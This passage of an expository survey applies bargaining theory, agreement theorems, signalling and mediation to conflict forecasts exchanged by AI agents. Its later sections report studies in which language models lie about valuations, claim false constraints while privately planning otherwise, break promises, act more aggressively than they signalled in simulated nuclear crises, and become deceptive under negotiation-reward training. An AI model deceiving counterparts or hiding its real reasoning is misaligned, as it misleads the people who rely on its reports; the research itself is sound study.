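If war costs the two sides a total of 0.2 of the prize, common 0.8-belief is enough to make a settlement possible, whereas the older limit required 0.9. If war cost only 0.04 in total, the two sides would need common 0.96-belief.

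Neeman also shows, with an example, that the limit cannot be tightened. Recast as a forecast of war, the example has three states with prior probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and side 1 wins in the first two. Side 1 can tell only whether the third state has occurred, and side 2 can tell only whether the first has. In the middle state, side 1 is certain of victory and side 2 puts side 1's chance at 0.8. Each side gives the middle state a probability of 0.8, so the estimates are common 0.8-belief and differ by exactly 0.2. If war costs each side 0.1, the only division both would accept gives 0.9 to side 1 and 0.1 to side 2. If the middle state were any less likely, no division would be acceptable to both.

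This leaves some room for distrust. Suppose each side states a final estimate, keeps to it after hearing the other's, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's is insincere. If both are sincere, their estimates are common 0.9-belief and cannot differ by more than 0.1, whatever an insincere rival might have been hiding.

Pacuit and Yang prove versions of the result for agents who use plausibility measures instead of ordinary probabilities. These measures may do no more than rank some possibilities above others. The agents need a way to add plausibilities, and either a way to multiply them or two further conditions on how they compare. Where a theory of belief lacks these properties, the result typically fails or becomes trivial.

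Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, cover agents that know each other's estimates only roughly. If it is common knowledge that each estimate lies in a certain range, the two ranges must overlap. Their approximate version allows for errors over some set of states B, where δ limits how badly either agent can misjudge whether the true state is in B, and ε limits the share of B in which the claim about the ranges is false. When the claim is true, the estimates differ by at most the combined width of the ranges plus 2(δ + ε). If two agents report ranges 0.05 wide and δ + ε is at most 0.05, their estimates therefore stay within a tolerance of 0.2.

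### Confirmed messages that fail to coordinate action

A settlement may also require the sides to act together, such as by standing down their forces at the same hour. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that almost common knowledge can be useless for such coordination. In the game, two players' computers automatically confirm each message, then each confirmation, until a message gets lost.

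Suppose side 1 sends side 2 the hour for both to stand down, and each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. The payoffs come from Morris (1999), *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. Each side gains 9 if both stand down, gets nothing if it stays on alert, and loses 10 if it stands down alone. Standing down is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival will do the same is at least 10/19, or about 53%.

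- If side 2 never learns the hour, it stays on alert.
- If side 1 gets no reply, either its message or the reply got lost. The probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99 × 0.01, so its own message is slightly more likely to be the lost one. The chance that side 2 will stand down is below 50%, and side 1 stays on alert.
- If side 2 replies but gets no confirmation, it reasons in the same way. Its reply probably got lost, in which case side 1 will stay on alert, so side 2 does too.

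The argument holds for any number of confirmations. Neither side ever stands down, even though an average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the failure persists with more realistic timing and in larger groups that never all meet at once.

The endless confirmations cause the problem. If side 1 sent a single message, with no reply allowed, side 1 could always stand down and side 2 could do so whenever the message arrived. Side 1 would then be 99% sure that side 2 would stand down too, and its average gain would be 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 10 = 8.81. As Morris observes, better information can reduce common p-belief. Designers of AI agents that must act together should therefore fix in advance which message is the last.

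Agreement about the odds is less fragile. Morris shows that it needs only weak common p-belief. A fact is weak common p-belief if it would be common p-belief among agents who ignored some of what they know. In the example with endless confirmations, the arrival of the first message is not common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. But it is weak common 0.99-belief, because it would be common 0.99-belief if the sides ignored the confirmations.

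The same condition is enough for an approximate no-trade theorem. Suppose it is weak common p-belief that side 1 puts its chance of winning at q1 or more and that side 2 puts side 1's chance at q2 or less. Morris proves that q1 − q2 is then at most 2(1 − p). If both sides prefer war to a settlement, their estimates must differ by at least the total cost of war. If that cost is 0.2, their willingness to fight cannot be weak common p-belief for any p above 0.9. Morris notes that the result holds even if there is some chance that traders are irrational, provided that trading has a cost, as war always does.

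### Agreement on a wrong estimate

An attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and a defender can guard only one of them. The attacker wins if it takes the unguarded route and loses otherwise. Each side chooses by tossing a fair coin and knows only its own choice.

| Attacker's route | Route the defender guards | Attacker's estimate that the attacker wins | Defender's estimate that the attacker wins | True chance |
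|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| north | south | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| south | north | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| south | south | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two sides agree before anyone speaks, and their estimates are common knowledge. They could announce 1/2 to each other forever without learning anything, although they would know exactly who would win if they pooled their information. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses an equivalent example with two coins and calls the result a false consensus.

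The example depends on the coins being exactly fair. Suppose both sides know that the defender guards the north with probability 0.51. An attacker that has chosen the south puts its chance of winning at 0.51, and one that has chosen the north puts it at 0.49. The defender's estimate is still 0.5, so the two estimates differ by only 0.01. But when the attacker announces 0.51, the defender can tell that it has chosen the south. A defender guarding the north then raises its estimate of the attacker's chance from 0.5 to 1, and the gap grows to 0.49 until the attacker hears the reply.

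If the agents had rounded their estimates to the nearest 0.05, they would both have said 0.5 and the false consensus would have lasted. The consensus would also have lasted if they had stopped talking once their estimates were within 0.2 of each other.

### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give a condition that rules out a false consensus. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Frongillo and colleagues measure the worth of side 1's information by how much it reduces the expected squared error of a forecast. Their condition requires this reduction to be no larger for someone who knows side 2's information than for someone who does not, both at the start and after anything the sides could reveal in conversation.

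The two-route example violates the condition badly. Learning the attacker's route leaves the forecast at 1/2 for someone who knows nothing else, but it reduces the squared error from 0.25 to zero for someone who already knows which route the defender guards.

Where the condition holds, close agreement implies accuracy, but the agreement has to be very close. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between the two final estimates, the theorem limits each estimate's average squared distance from the fully informed one to 10 × ε^(1/3). With a typical gap of 0.2, ε is 0.01 and the limit is about 2.2, which is no help because even a forecaster who ignored all the evidence and reported the prior would have an average squared distance of at most 0.25. The limit falls below 0.25 only when the typical gap is less than about 0.008. The real error may be far smaller than the limit, but if two sides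 stop talking once they are close enough to settle, this theorem does not guarantee that their estimates are accurate.

Kong and Schoenebeck instead require the sides' information to be independent given the outcome. Two spies who watch the same army and make unrelated mistakes would satisfy this condition. Under this condition, one exchange of exact estimates combines all the evidence. For example, if the prior is 1/2 and the two estimates of side 1's chance are 0.7 and 0.4, the odds of 7 to 3 and 2 to 3 multiply to 14 to 9, a probability of about 0.61.

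Each side's knowledge of its own army usually fails this test. In the example of the two armies, the quality of one side's troops is independent of the quality of the other's before the war. But if a side with poor troops wins, its rival's troops were probably poor too, so the two qualities are not independent given the outcome.

The condition that Frongillo and colleagues use is easier to satisfy here. It holds in Fey and Ramsay's richer bargaining example, because the effect of side 1's strength on the odds does not depend on side 2's. It narrowly fails for the two armies, because learning the quality of side 1's troops reduces the expected squared error more for someone who knows the quality of side 2's troops (by 0.025) than for someone who does not (by 0.0225). The sides still reach the correct odds, because each side's estimate reveals the quality of its troops. The risk of agreeing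 on a wrong estimate is greatest when facts matter mainly in combination, such as a route and its guard or a weapon and the defense against it.

Such facts can also discourage experts from speaking first. Kong and Schoenebeck give a new proof of a result about forecasters who are paid according to how much they improve a shared forecast. With fair coins, an expert who knew only the attacker's route would earn nothing by revealing it first and the full reward by revealing it after the defender's position was public. When the experts' information is independent given the outcome, they do best to reveal it immediately. An arbitration panel that paid AI agents for accuracy would therefore need to choose the order of speaking carefully.

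### Settlements based on a wrong estimate

Agreement ends mutual optimism even if the agreed estimate is wrong. In the two-route example, if war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, both expect 0.4 from fighting and accept an even split. Yet one side would certainly win, and if it knew this, it would expect 0.9 from war.

Suppose the attacker has accepted the split and its satellites then show that its route is unguarded. It now expects 0.9 from war but holds only 0.5. The defender still gives itself an even chance, so their estimates of their own success sum to 1.5, above the limit of 1.2 for a settlement. Mutual optimism has returned. If both sides had seen the pictures, they would agree on the odds again, but the attacker would demand at least 0.9. In either case, the attacker has a reason to reject the terms it accepted.

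Routes are a special case because both sides can change them. The attacker would not reveal its route, since the defender would move to block it. A neutral program that took in both choices and reported only the true odds would also reveal the route, because each side could work out the other's choice from the odds. For a war that might start next month, 1/2 may be a better forecast than one based on today's positions. But an ally's reliability or a flaw in a weapon may not change for years, and an estimate that leaves out such a fact stays wrong until a test or a leak exposes it.

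Agents settling lawsuits can often stop exchanging evidence once their estimates agree, because a court will usually enforce the settlement even if a document found later shows who would have won. Agents acting for governments would have more reason to continue, or to specify in the settlement how its terms would change if particular facts came to light.

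## Can a rival's conflict forecast be believed?

The results on agreement assume that each side announces the estimate it holds, but in a dispute a side may do better to announce a different one. Fearon argues that a side that seems strong may win concessions now and deter challenges later, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength. It may also want to conceal a strength that its rival could counter, such as the attacker's choice of route in the earlier example, or hide its readiness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Leaders may also boast to rally their own troops, as Debs noted of 1914.

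### Why a weak side copies a strong one

A stated forecast of victory is cheap talk. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) defines cheap talk as communication that affects payoffs, although sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and that the receiver cannot check directly.

In the earlier bargaining example, side 2 would win a war with probability 3/4 if it is strong and 1/4 if it is weak. War costs each side 0.1 of the prize, and side 1 makes a single offer. Side 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that side 2 is strong, so it offers 0.15, and a strong side 2 fights. Now let side 2 announce its chance of victory before side 1 makes the offer. If side 1 believed the announcement, side 2 would get the following:

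| Side 2's true strength | If it announces 0.75 | If it announces 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.65 (accepts an offer of 0.65) | 0.65 (refuses an offer of 0.15 and fights) |
| weak | 0.65 (accepts an offer of 0.65) | 0.15 (accepts an offer of 0.15) |

A weak side 2 would gain 0.5 by copying the strong side's announcement if side 1 believed it. Side 1 therefore hears 0.75 from every rival, learns nothing and still offers 0.15. War breaks out 30% of the time, as it did without the announcement. Partial trust does not help either. If side 1 responded to a forecast of 0.75 with the better offer only one time in ten, a weak side 2 would average 0.20 by exaggerating, still more than 0.15. A longer conversation would also fail, because a weak side can copy every message.

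Fearon proves a general version of this result. If an announcement does not itself change either side's payoffs, side 1 makes the same demand whatever its rival announces, and the risk of war does not change. (The proof leaves out equilibria in which side 1 chooses its demand at random.) Fearon argues that this is why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. The Germans would have had no reason to believe the answers.

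In this example, honesty would benefit only side 1, whose average payoff would rise from 0.64 to 0.70. A strong side 2 gets 0.65 whether it settles or fights, so it has little reason to look for a way to prove its strength.

Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Truthful AI Advisors* cites a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that such messages can convey only coarse categories. Here side 2 always wants a larger offer, whatever its strength, so even a coarse message carries no information. Fearon allows another exception for rivals that meet often enough in similar disputes to build a reputation.

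### Signals that a weak side cannot afford

An announcement can be informative if it burdens the side that makes it. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public statements that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. The burden must be heavier for a weak side than for a strong one, or a weak side will copy the signal.

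Suppose side 1 now always offers side 2 a share equal to its estimate of side 2's chance of winning. It offers 0.75 to a rival it considers strong and 0.25 to one it considers weak. War is still worth 0.65 to a strong side and 0.15 to a weak one. A weak side gains 0.5 if it passes for strong. A strong side gains only 0.1 by proving its strength, because it could otherwise fight and get 0.65. Side 2 therefore cannot signal its strength by spending money, since any sum large enough to deter a weak side from bluffing would also deter a strong side from signalling.

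Mobilizing troops can credibly signal strength because it may start a war, which a weak side has more reason to fear. Let r be the probability that mobilization leads to war. A weak side gets 0.75 − 0.6r on average by mobilizing and 0.25 by admitting its weakness, so it will be honest only if r is at least 5/6. At r = 5/6, a strong side gets about 0.67 by mobilizing, slightly more than it would get by fighting, so it sends the signal. If 30% of rivals are strong, war breaks out 25% of the time. Without signals, side 1 would offer its average estimate of 0.40, strong rivals would refuse, and war would break out 30% of the time. In this example, the signal fully reveals the rival's strength but prevents very few wars.

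Fearon warns that costly signals can even raise the risk of war. If 90% of rivals were strong, side 1 would offer 0.70 without any signal, and every rival would accept. But if side 1 took a failure to mobilize as a sign of weakness, every strong rival would mobilize, and war would break out 75% of the time.

### Showing the evidence

A side that can prove its strength does not need to run this risk. Suppose side 2's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, inspectors can confirm which it is, and side 1 again offers its best estimate of that chance. If side 2 never admitted inspectors, it would get 0.5 whatever its chance. It would therefore admit them if its chance were 0.75, and get 0.75. Side 1 would then respond to a refusal by offering 0.375, the average of 0.25 and 0.5, so side 2 would also admit inspectors if its chance were 0.5. Side 1 could then infer from a refusal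 that side 2's chance was 0.25.

Game theorists call this process unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces it to work from the early 1980s and lists conditions under which it fails. It can fail if side 1 is unsure whether its rival can prove its strength, because a refusal is then weaker evidence that the rival is weak. It can also fail if providing proof takes a lot of resources.

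DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example is an inspection that reveals too much. Side 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army would also find out which. Suppose that a sneak attack on the right place raises side 1's payoff by 0.10 and lowers side 2's by 0.20, while an attack on the wrong place lowers side 1's by 0.15. Without an inspection, side 1 will not attack the weak point, because guessing its location would lose 0.025 on average. After an inspection, side 1 would offer a strong side 2 the 0.65 needed to avoid war and then attack the weak point, leaving side 2 with 0.45. A strong side 2 gets 0.65 if it refuses the inspection and fights, so it refuses. War can therefore occur even though side 2 could have proved both its strength and the location of its weak point.

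Even slight harm from inspection would have made side 2 refuse, because an informed side 1 offers only what side 2 could get by fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure to a party that would use full information in this way. It finds that in some equilibria the side with the evidence does as well as if it had committed in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and in others it does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

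Some strengths disappear once a side proves them. Side 2's chance of winning might be 3/4 only because it has found a flaw in side 1's air-defense software. If it demonstrates the flaw, side 1 can repair it, and side 2's chance falls to 1/4. Limited inspections can sometimes avoid this problem, for example by letting inspectors count troops without seeing the weak point, but they cannot help when the strength comes from the secret itself.

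### A mediator that passes on less than it hears

A mediator can encourage honest reports without money, power or information of its own. *Mediation and Peace* (2015), by Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, develops an idea of the game theorist Roger Myerson. In its model, each side tells the mediator in confidence whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then either recommends a division or refuses to continue, and war follows unless both sides accept a recommendation.

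*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a version of this model in which the prize is worth 100 and war reduces it to 70. Two equal sides get 35 each from a war, while a strong side takes all 70 from a weak one. If each side has an even chance of being strong, a strong side with no other information expects 52.5 from war, so it refuses an even split. If both sides told each other the truth, they could settle on 50–50 when they were equal and 70–30 when they were not. But a weak side that claimed to be strong would then get 70 instead of 50 from a weak rival, and at least 30 from a strong one, so honesty would not last in direct talks.

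The best mediator follows these rules:

| What the sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| both weak | recommends 50–50 |
| one strong, one weak | recommends 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| both strong | recommends 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise refuses to continue |

A weak side gains by lying to the mediator if its rival is weak. If its rival is strong, the mediator may end the talks, and the weak side then gets nothing from the war. On average it gets 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth. A strong side that receives a recommendation of 50–50 cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. The chance that the rival is strong is 4/7, so war is worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, and the strong side may as well accept. If the mediator had told it that the rival was weak, it would have fought, because war would have been worth 70. If everyone is honest and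 accepts, war occurs only when both sides are strong and the mediator ends the talks, so the probability of peace is 87.5%.

The mediator must be willing to let a war happen, since otherwise every weak side would claim to be strong. Casella and colleagues cite Fey and Ramsay's 2010 result that a mediator offers no advantage over direct talks when each side is hiding its cost of fighting rather than its strength.

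Casella and colleagues tested the theory with 144 people, mostly students, in 12 sessions at Columbia University. Each player's chance of being strong in a given round was 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the other half. Players met a new random opponent each round. They played 20 rounds sending messages directly to each other, 20 with a computer mediator that followed the best rules, and 20 with another participant as mediator. A screen displayed the computer's rules throughout. The table combines the honesty rates with the peace rates from an earlier version of the paper.

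| Chance of being strong | Result | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best possible with a mediator, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Weak players who admitted weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| 1/2 | Rounds that ended in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | Weak players who admitted weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| 1/3 | Rounds that ended in peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

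Confidential messages to the computer roughly doubled honesty among weak players but did not make peace more common. One reason is that the best rules work only if weak players never lie. If one in ten lies, a strong player who is recommended a 50–50 split is slightly more likely to face a weak rival. War is then worth about 50.3 to strong players, so they should refuse a split that gives them 50. If strong players refused every even split, the probability of peace would fall to about 56% even if all reports were honest. In the sessions where players had an even chance of being strong, honest strong players refused more than a third of the even splits the computer recommended.

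This explanation does not apply when the chance of being strong is 1/3, because the best mediator then hides nothing and the players' willingness to accept does not depend on small lies. In that case, the false claims themselves caused much of the failure. The computer refused to mediate 228 times, but would have refused only 107 times if every weak player had been honest. Such mistakes usually reduced a player's payoff only slightly, so the players had little incentive to correct them.

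Less ambitious rules may work better in practice. Suppose each side has an even chance of being strong. The mediator could always recommend a 70–30 split to unequal sides, but recommend 50–50 to two strong sides only one time in five and otherwise end the talks. Casella and colleagues calculate that peace would have an 80% chance if everyone were honest, and that a few lies would not lead strong players to refuse. A program could serve as this mediator, and it could commit more credibly than a diplomat to ending talks. Both sides would still have to trust it to keep their reports secret.

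### Agents that read each other's code

Two AI agents could show each other the code that determines their choices. In a 2004 example by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such early designs brittle because they depend on an exact match.

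DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this approach to private information. Their agents disclose evidence on the condition that the rival's program will disclose its own and use what it learns only as agreed. In the example with the weak point, side 2's program would work roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether side 1's program will offer a proven strong rival at least 0.65 and leave the weak point alone.
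2. If so, it lets side 1's program see the evidence.
3. If not, it reveals nothing.

Side 1 has reason to submit such a program because it gets 0.35 by settling with a strong side 2 and only 0.15 by fighting it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure if the others joined forces to punish it. These outcomes include peaceful ones that ordinary disclosure cannot produce.

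To avoid depending on an exact match, each program can simulate the other and cooperate if the other does. Two programs could simulate each other forever, so DiGiovanni and Clifton make each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. A cheater can exploit this slightly. If the probability is 1%, their formula limits the cheater's gain to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

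Reading each other's code makes better outcomes possible but does not guarantee them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if players' definite choices form an equilibrium when they can't see each other's code, those choices remain an equilibrium when they can see any amount of it. For instance, if either side can start a war alone, two programs that always attack are still in equilibrium.

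In practice, an agent must also prove that the code it has shared really controls its behavior, and that code may contain the secrets the agent wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed computing environment, where they can inspect each other fully but report only what their programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, so agents from different developers might not be able to read each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton thought that no AI system had the transparency their method requires.

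Inspection also covers only the agent, not its owner. At best, the weights would show how the agent turns evidence into a forecast. If a government gave its agent forged reports about its own army, the agent could honestly report an inflated chance of victory. And if the agent is only an adviser, an official can change its forecast before sending it.

### Whether reasoning is harder to fake than a number

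An agent could send its reasoning along with its forecast, which would give a rival more to examine than a bare 0.75. If the reasoning mentions forty air-defense batteries, for example, the rival can try to count them in satellite pictures. It can also ask follow-up questions and look for contradictions. But the reasoning helps only to the extent that it contains facts the rival can check, and disclosing those facts has the drawbacks already described. The rest is still cheap talk, and a language model can write a fluent case for 0.75 as easily as for 0.25. Even an honest argument may persuade a rival more than it should.

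The model's private reasoning would be more revealing than an argument written for the rival. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares agents' private reasoning with the messages they sent in supply-chain bargaining. Some buyers claimed constraints that did not exist, or called an offer final while privately planning to continue. Outright deception made up only 1.4% or 4.0% of the classified turns in an average negotiation, depending on the type of buyer, while truthful disclosure made up about half. These rates are rough, because a language model classified the turns and nobody checked its labels against human judgments. The experimenters could read both the reasoning and the messages, but a real rival would see only what the other side chose to send. If the rival demanded the private reasoning, the agent's owner could have the agent write a second version for the rival to read.

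### How often language models misreport

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an exchange of forecasts. Two copies of one model divide 100 tokens. Each has a private valuation. After three rounds of discussion, each states a valuation, which may be false, and receives tokens in proportion to it. If both true valuations are 50 and one copy states 150 while the other states 50, the first gets 75 tokens instead of 50.

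Zaman and colleagues ran 5,400 of these negotiations with six models and counted any statement more than 10% above the truth as a lie. They varied the penalty for a misstatement, the gap between the true valuations, and the instructions, which ranged from banning manipulation to permitting it. The penalty had the largest effect, more than twice that of the instructions. The five reasoning models lied less as the penalty rose, but the sixth, a Llama model, hardly responded. Only 6% of Claude's lies overstated the truth by more than 200 points, against 76% to 100% for the other reasoning models.

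Penalties work in this experiment because the experimenters know the true valuations. It would be hard to penalize a false forecast of war, because a government that announced a 0.75 chance of victory and then lost could reply that its forecast had allowed a one in four chance of defeat.

A rival's record of honesty in other work would not help much either. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated others in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055.

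Other experiments test whether models act as they announce. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each side declared an intended action and chose an actual one from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and counted the actual action as matching the declared one if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

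| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive than signal | Action less aggressive than signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's signals were least reliable when an error would have been most dangerous, which matters more to a rival than the averages. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. But when it chose an action scored between 200 and 500, which meant nuclear threats or worse, it exceeded its signal 70% of the time.

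Bluffing also made honest warnings less useful. In one game, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear threat but took only conventional action. On the next turn, it both signaled and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, citing earlier gaps between GPT-5.2's signals and actions. A random accident, generated by the simulation's rules, then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war. Such accidents may account for some of the recorded gaps between signals and actions, so the table probably overstates deliberate deception somewhat. Across all the games, the models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the rival backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time.

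Messages about intentions can still coincide with less conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or wait, and the game ends when either attacks. Each agent does best by attacking while the other waits, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. Four models played 80 games without messages and 80 with non-binding public messages. War occurred in 65% of the games without messages and 42.5% of those with them.

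The content of the messages can't explain much of this difference, because nearly all of the wars began in the first period, before the agents had seen each other's messages. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made the agents more patient. The agents also had no hidden strength to report, so the experiment does not show that they would have believed a forecast.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break their promises when doing so benefits them. The models were tested in games where groups of three to five agents announce an action and then choose one.

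Lying also seems to help the liar, though only slightly. *PieArena* (2026) analyzed 3,270 negotiations between language models that ended in deals benefiting both sides. An agent that told one more lie per message than its rival got a share about 3.2 percentage points larger. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the lies caused the gain.

An owner who trains an agent to win better terms may therefore unintentionally teach it to lie. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the value of its deals produces deceptive policies under several training setups. A general-purpose model's honesty is thus only weak evidence that a version a government or company has trained for negotiation will be honest. An owner who wanted a rival to believe its agent's forecasts could use a separate model to make them, reward that model only for accuracy,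 and let the rival's experts inspect the training.

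## Do people and language models learn from a rival's willingness to fight?

A rival can lie about its forecast, but its decision to fight or hold back may still reveal something about its strength. The theorems assume that each side uses this evidence. A rival that agrees to fight is probably strong if war needs both sides' consent, and a rival that holds back is probably weak if either side can attack alone. Economists have tested whether people draw these inferences, and most participants gave too little weight to their rivals' choices.

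### Bets that nobody should accept

In 2001, Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat tested a betting game much like Milgrom and Stokey's example. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer ran the game again with higher stakes in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (2008). The game has four equally likely states, and a bet goes ahead only if both players accept. The table gives the points each player gains or loses compared with declining.

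| State | What player 1 learns | What player 2 learns | Player 1's result from a bet | Player 2's result from a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | A | +31 | −33 |
| B | A or B | B or C | −29 | +27 |
| C | C or D | B or C | +19 | −21 |
| D | C or D | D | −17 | +15 |

The two players together lose 2 points on every bet, so a bet resembles a war with a small cost of fighting. Yet a naive player 1 always expects to gain 1 point on average, and a naive player 2 who has learned "B or C" expects to gain 3. As in Milgrom and Stokey's example, each refusal gives the other player a reason to refuse. Player 2 declines in state A, so player 1 should decline after learning "A or B". Player 2 should then decline after learning "B or C", and player 1 after learning "C or D".

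Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 25 rounds, each against a new random opponent, and paid them one cent per point. Anyone who declined a bet played another uncertain game with an average payoff of 36 points, the baseline used here, so nobody had a reason to bet just because they liked gambling.

Player 2 almost always chose correctly when the outcome was certain, betting 5.5% of the time when sure to lose and 96.7% of the time when sure to win. But player 2 also bet about 45% of the time after learning "B or C", and player 1 bet often too, though less than player 2.

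Some of these bets were sensible responses to other people's mistakes. So many players bet with "A or B" that betting with "B or C" lost less than a cent on average. Those mistakes don't justify a bet by a player 1 who had learned "A or B". A rival who knows that the state is A almost never accepts, so at the observed rates, offering to bet lost player 1 more than 5 cents on average. As Rogers and colleagues point out, people bet less often where betting lost them more, so they seem to have had some sense of the danger without working it out.

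Players were slow to learn from experience. In Sonsino, Erev and Gilat's original experiment, about a fifth of those in player 2's position bet in the early rounds even when they were certain to lose. Betting continued after many rounds, as it did when Ylva Søvik repeated the experiment in 2004. Rates in the Caltech and UCLA sessions started lower but were still well above zero at the end. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (2015), Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues found conditions in which people bet more often than they would have by choosing at random, even after 250 rounds with immediate feedback. Their explanation is that people choose whatever worked in a small number of similar past cases. Governments have few past wars to learn from, so they could easily make the same mistake.

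People can also overestimate how carefully their rivals reason. In a three-state betting game that Brocas, Carrillo, Camerer and Wang tested in 2010, a player who declines to bet gets 10 points. Player 1 learns either "A or B" or "C", and player 2 learns either "A" or "B or C". A player 1 who knows only "A or B" should decline, because player 2 never bets in state A, but about 62% bet anyway. With the payoffs in one version of the game, a player 2 who had learned "B or C" would therefore have gained 3.7 points on average by betting. Only about 34% bet. Some of the others may have disliked the risk, but some probably expected player 1 to reason correctly.

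### Too much peace in the compromise game

Carrillo and Palfrey tested the opposite inference, using the game in which either player can force a fight and the stronger one always wins. In theory, nobody compromises in this game. The experiment had 56 Princeton students in five sessions. In each of 40 rounds, the computer gave every student a new opponent and a private strength from 1 to 100. The winner of a fight got 95 points and the loser got 5. If both retreated, each got 40 points in some sessions and 50 in others. Opponents chose simultaneously in 20 rounds and in turn in the rest. Each student had to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly before any paid rounds.

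Almost all the students fought when their strength was above some cutpoint and retreated when it was below. The last column of the table gives the cutpoint that would have earned the most against the other students' actual choices.

| When the player chose | Points for compromise | Share who fought | Median cutpoint | Best cutpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the rival | 40 | 66% | 37.5 | 17 |
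| At the same time as the rival | 50 | 57% | 45.5 | 26 |
| Before the rival | 40 | 59% | 42.5 | 15 |
| Before the rival | 50 | 54% | 42 | 18 |
| After seeing the rival retreat | 40 | 64% | 36 | 18 |
| After seeing the rival retreat | 50 | 57% | 38 | 26 |

In rounds where one student chose first, both students retreated in about 15% of games when compromise was worth 40 points and about 20% when it was worth 50. Students with a strength below 20 almost never fought, while those above 70 almost always did.

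Doubts about whether other people would reason correctly cannot explain most of this peace. The best cutpoints already allow for other people's mistakes, and 73% of the estimated cutpoints were at least 5 points higher than the best one. For example, suppose a compromise is worth 40 points and rivals retreat when their strength is below 37.5. A player with a strength of 25 would beat two-thirds of the rivals who retreat, so forcing a fight against them is worth 65 points on average. The typical student with a strength of 25 instead retreated, hoping for the 40-point compromise.

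Kindness is not a good explanation either. Fights destroyed nothing in this experiment. When a compromise gave each student 40 points, the pair got 80 in total, whereas a fight gave them 100. Over many rounds with random strengths, a group that always fought would have earned more than one that always compromised, with the earnings spread just as evenly. If students had wanted to return a favor, those who saw their rival retreat would have fought less than those who moved first, but if anything they fought more.

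In theory, that last difference should not exist. A first mover's choice matters only if the rival then retreats, so the first mover should reason like someone who has already seen the rival retreat. Those who moved second seem to have found it easier to recognize that a retreating rival was probably weak. But the raw difference in fight rates is not statistically significant, and it becomes only marginally significant after Carrillo and Palfrey adjust for the strengths that the students happened to draw.

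The students also learned little. From the first ten rounds of each version to the last ten, fight rates rose by 5 to 17 percentage points in four of the six conditions and fell in the other two. Carrillo and Palfrey call all four increases statistically significant, but in a standard test on their printed figures, only the increase from 61% to 70% is clearly significant. Even experienced players often did not fight.

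In both experiments, people gave too much weight to the strength of an average rival, so they were too willing to bet in one game and too reluctant to attack in the other. The same mistake therefore causes conflict when both sides must agree to it and prevents it when either side can start it.

### A formula for the mistake

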